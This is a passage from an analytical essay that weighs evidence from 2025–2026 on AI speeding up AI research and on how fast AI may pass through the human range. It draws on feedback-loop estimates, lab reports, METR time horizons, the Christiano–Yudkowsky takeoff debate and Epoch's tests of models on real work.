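For the return to research they use 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while the resources going into research also roughly tripled. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The last number is 6.5, because a model gains about 6.5 points when its computing power, or the efficiency of its algorithms, grows by a factor of 2.7. The middle number must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point must make AI research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

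Nobody has measured the middle number directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic engineers have since estimated in a company survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

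The full product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, and it plays the same role as *k* in the domino sum. At 0.6, feedback would eventually make progress a little over twice as fast as growth in staff and computing power alone would. If those inputs stopped growing, progress would slow.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true average below 9%. But an average since early 2025 may understate the newest models' effect. The group also expects the return to rise, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

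The threshold is uncertain too. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list include algorithms improving tenfold a year and only 2.5-fold a year. If research inputs only tripled, the first estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, and the second raises it to about 18%. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore decent but not strong evidence that the loop has been too weak so far, and we can infer little from it about the next few years.

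Tadepalli asks whether feedback would become strong enough as AI took over more research tasks. In the model, AI must keep learning to do new tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit progress. It must also keep getting cheaper to run, or a fixed stock of chips will have to cover more and more tasks. Each rate has a threshold of 1. On recent trends, the rate of spread to new tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold, while the rate for falling running costs is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both rates passed the threshold in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which could make an intelligence explosion harder, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make one easier.

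Even if the loop became strong enough, it might not stay so. AI probably helps with some parts of building a model more than others, and some parts have little left to gain. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. In an experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, AI agents ran out of gains in this way when they tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than human progress did. The result comes from one task and a single run of the agent, but it looks more like progress stalling at an obstacle than like each improvement leading to the next.

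### What the laboratories report

Much of the evidence that the loop is getting stronger comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds Itself*, published in June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Favaro and Clark also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, beat them 64% of the time.

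An eightfold increase in code does not mean an eightfold increase in research, because Claude may write more lines for the same job and engineers may now build things that weren't worth building before. Anthropic's engineers put their gain at about half the growth in code, and technical workers in a METR survey put theirs at only 1.4 to 2 times. Self-reports can also mislead, and a METR experiment in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has taken over each, but as Tadepalli points out, it published only the totals. The company was also preparing to go public when Favaro and Clark's article appeared, which gave it a reason to make Claude look impressive, although the article called for an industry-wide pause in AI development.

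The comparison of research decisions may be the most informative of these results, because many researchers expect judgement to be harder to automate. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Eleven named computing power as a limit. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of AI recursively improving itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

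Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had watched the technology improve up close. They had also chosen to work for firms whose investors reward bold promises, whereas one PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked looking like crackpots. The 25 participants were not a representative sample, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of those who took part through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviews took place before any 2026 models came out.

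### The stage reached by 2026

The evidence best fits the stage in Yudkowsky's 2002 paper in which the AI does a significant share of the work but progress still depends mainly on human creativity. The 64% result is a possible sign of the next stage, in which the AI and its programmers make the same kinds of improvement. The paper also has a parallel list of stages based on whether improvements lead to further ones. On that list, the NanoGPT experiment points to an earlier stage, where steady gains need exponentially more computing power.

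Nothing yet shows open-ended self-improvement, which requires progress to continue without programmers but not to speed up. At *p* = 0.5 in the growth equation, *A* rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. An AI on that path would eventually pass any fixed level, including the human level. A low measured return is therefore a stronger argument against a hard takeoff than against the 2002 paper's conclusion that AI would not stay near human level, although if growth were slow enough, it could stay there for a long time.

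In today's loop, AI agents help laboratories write code and run experiments, and the laboratories use the results to train successor models, whereas a seed AI would rewrite its own code. In May 2026 Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes his description of a future in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement. Removing people would shorten each round, but every new model would still need a training run, and experiments would still use much of the computing power. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for training.

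## Does AI pass quickly through the human range?

Yudkowsky's other argument in Part III would hold even if the feedback were weak. He argues that *Homo sapiens* was simply the first species clever enough to study its own evolution. It reached that point recently, and nothing suggests that evolution had hit a limit there. If intelligence has a limit, he thinks it would be "an astonishing coincidence" if it were at the human level.

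Even if human evolution had hit a barrier, that barrier would apply to natural selection working on neurons, and not necessarily to programmers working with transistors. Yudkowsky draws an analogy to Go, in which a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Similarly, an AI would stay at the human level for long only if something blocked every way forward at exactly that level. He therefore sees "no current grounds" to predict that AI will stay for "an extended period" within the **human range**, the span of ability between an ordinary person and an outstanding one.

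### The advantages of a machine mind

The paper lists advantages that a machine might have over a brain, and speed is the most striking. A processor performs two billion steps a second, ten million times as many as a neuron, which performs 200. But the brain has about 100 trillion connections working at once, and a computer has to use most of its speed to make up for that. If each signal across a connection counts as one step, a single processor from 2002 would need nearly four months to do what a fully active brain does in one second. Yudkowsky therefore expected the first gains in simple, routine chains of thought. A whole artificial mind would think faster than a human only with far more hardware or a much more efficient design.

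An AI can also add hardware. The paper compares this with the growth of the brain, and its arithmetic is correct, since a sixfold increase takes about 2.6 doublings, or 3.9 years at eighteen months each. But evolution also rewired the brain as it grew, and adding chips doesn't rewire an AI. Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that a project with an impressive result might raise enough money to buy hundreds of times as much computing power. Even a hundredfold increase equals ten years of growth at that rate.

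Yudkowsky also expected machines to combine better than people do. He writes that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. People have to form teams because nobody can build a bigger person, whereas an AI project could put all its hardware into one mind.

The remaining advantages, an AI's access to its own code and a built-in sense for code, fit today's systems less well. A language model's abilities lie in billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and no programmer can read them like an ordinary program. Models have become very good at writing code, but that skill doesn't let them find and rewrite a faulty memory among their own numbers.

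### What the argument leaves out

The time AI spends in the human range depends on how wide the range is and how fast AI is improving when it gets there. The coincidence argument doesn't establish either, so AI may take a long time to pass through the range even if it doesn't stop there.

"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" argues in Part I that all people share the same complex mental machinery and differ comparatively little, which is a reason to think the human range is narrow. Its list of AI's advantages gives some reason to expect AI to cross that range quickly. But these are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

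The argument also assumes that human ability and the obstacles facing AI are unrelated. This isn't quite true for language models. They learn from human writing, people grade many of their answers, and human researchers design their training. It might well be no coincidence if an AI that only imitated people levelled off near their ability.

This objection is strongest where only people can judge the result. A model that learns from millions of writers can combine more knowledge than any one of them has, and a model that trains on problems with checkable answers can find solutions nobody has shown it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go without any human games. Dependence on human researchers could hold AI progress to the pace of human research, but that would not stop it at the human level.

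### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known case against a sudden jump in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world almost as much. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This takeoff is "slow" only compared with Yudkowsky's, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in Christiano's account of the present.

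In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay in a long online exchange. Christiano said AI would probably "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". He expected that at some point it would double the productivity of AI research as a whole, and that another doubling might follow six months later and the next three months after that. He argued that if an AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier AI could have done so in a month, years before, and that the earlier one would be the one that mattered.

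Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the impact on the world. Christiano had already addressed this example in his essay. He argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful in the way that developers select AI systems, so the comparison is little evidence of how usefulness will grow. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows that a small change in design can open up many fields at once. It does show that such changes are possible, but one case isn't enough to establish that they are typical, and Christiano's explanation covers that case reasonably well.

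Yudkowsky also returned to the nuclear reactor analogy. He agreed that systems that are mediocre at improving themselves will come before systems that are great at it, but thought the gap might be only a month or an hour, because a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves so differently from one of 1.001. This assumes that the feedback passes the threshold and that each round is short, and neither assumption follows from the coincidence argument. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, so that growth would stay near its usual rate until the end.

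AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI, mostly sided with Christiano in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It was unconvinced by the arguments for expecting a large jump, because such jumps are very rare in technology generally, but it called the question open.

Continuous progress can still be fast. In Tom Davidson's model, discussed in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Someone who accepts Christiano's or Davidson's view can therefore also accept the 2002 paper's conclusion, if "an extended period" means decades.

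Yudkowsky's later warnings don't depend on a sudden jump either. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had already told Christiano that this outcome wouldn't change if the economy first doubled over four years. The book's thesis requires AI to far exceed human ability and people to fail to control it, which could also happen after a gradual takeoff.

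### Chess, Go and photographs

Games provide the longest record of machines crossing the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882 for the best human on record. The first complete chess program, in 1957, apparently played at about 800. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning a match doesn't establish a higher rating. The crossing took about 49 years, ending in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2,851.

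AI Impacts (2020) also found that Go programs took over 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Programs that classify photographs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years, but that is a much narrower range than beginner to champion.

The chess record supports the coincidence argument and counts against a quick crossing. Computers gained about 43 Elo points a year on their way through the human range. From 2006 to 2020, the best rating rose about 47 points a year, to 3,558. Reaching the human level did not noticeably change the pace, and the range was wide enough that crossing it took half a century. The early ratings are uncertain because AI Impacts could not trace the source of the 1957 figure, but an error of a few hundred points would not reduce the crossing time from decades to months.

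Yudkowsky could fairly object that chess programs did not improve themselves. People, often in small teams, wrote them and bought faster computers to run them. A single system can cross the human range much faster than a field does. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to being stronger than the best humans in days, but only after researchers had spent decades learning how to build it.

### From one hour to twenty-seven

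For general AI, the closest measure to an Elo rating is the **time horizon**, which is how long a task takes skilled people when a model succeeds at it half the time. METR measures this by giving models a large set of mostly software tasks and timing skilled people on the same work. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

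The horizon's doubling time has shortened. Greenblatt (2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The new figure is about 110 days. METR has changed its tasks, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they look more like acceleration than a slowdown near the human level. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in just under two years.

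However, a time horizon of 27 hours doesn't place a model at a particular point in the human range. The model still fails half the tasks of that length, and we can infer little from the figure about work without a clear right answer. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried them. In that kind of work, AI has passed much of the human range within a few years.

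A heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might have doubled the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If so, at least one company has reached the milestone Christiano described, and the time until the next doubling will be a good test of his view.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

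Yudkowsky and Christiano found few predictions on which they clearly disagreed, but one was about mathematics. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance at under 8% that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky had put it above 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

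Christiano had written that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also thought the result would reveal little about whether progress is continuous, because nobody had yet invested much in machine theorem proving. His second point seems stronger, because both men had thought gold unlikely and their estimates differed only by a factor of two, which makes the result weak evidence for either theory. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was far harder, and both models failed it.

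### Work without an answer key

Most work can't be checked by a computer the way a proof can. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for them. Their research group, Epoch AI, instead gave models some of its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. The top-scoring models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

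The next month, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to improve itself.

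But an AI can fall short of Epoch's staff and still be within the human range. Many capable people would also fail that standard, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The test covers only one organisation's work, and a model that scores 82% may be close to passing. The test is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do in a job, but weaker evidence about how long the gap will last.

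METR found a similar gap in tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks resemble the parts of AI research that are hardest to automate, such as deciding what is worth studying.

Yudkowsky deserves credit for seeing no reason, in the 2002 paper, to expect an AI whose abilities were balanced like a person's. Partly for that reason, he called human-equivalent AI a "chimera." Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly describes Claude Fable 5.2 as often as good as an expert but well behind people at important parts of many tasks. The leading models are also uneven in different ways. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points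 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Such unevenness makes it hard to say when AI enters or leaves the human range, since a system may be far above it in one skill and below it in another. *AGI is not a milestone* also rejects the idea of a single threshold, but concludes from this that the arrival of general AI will have no immediate impact on the world. Yudkowsky thought AI would soon surpass human ability. The absence of a threshold does not by itself support either forecast, because a system with uneven abilities could stop improving or improve quickly, depending on which abilities it lacks.

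Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. If AI keeps doing worse on such tasks than on those with checkable answers, it could stay in the human range for longer than Yudkowsky expected. Developers can train a model on millions of proofs and programs that a computer checks in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good.
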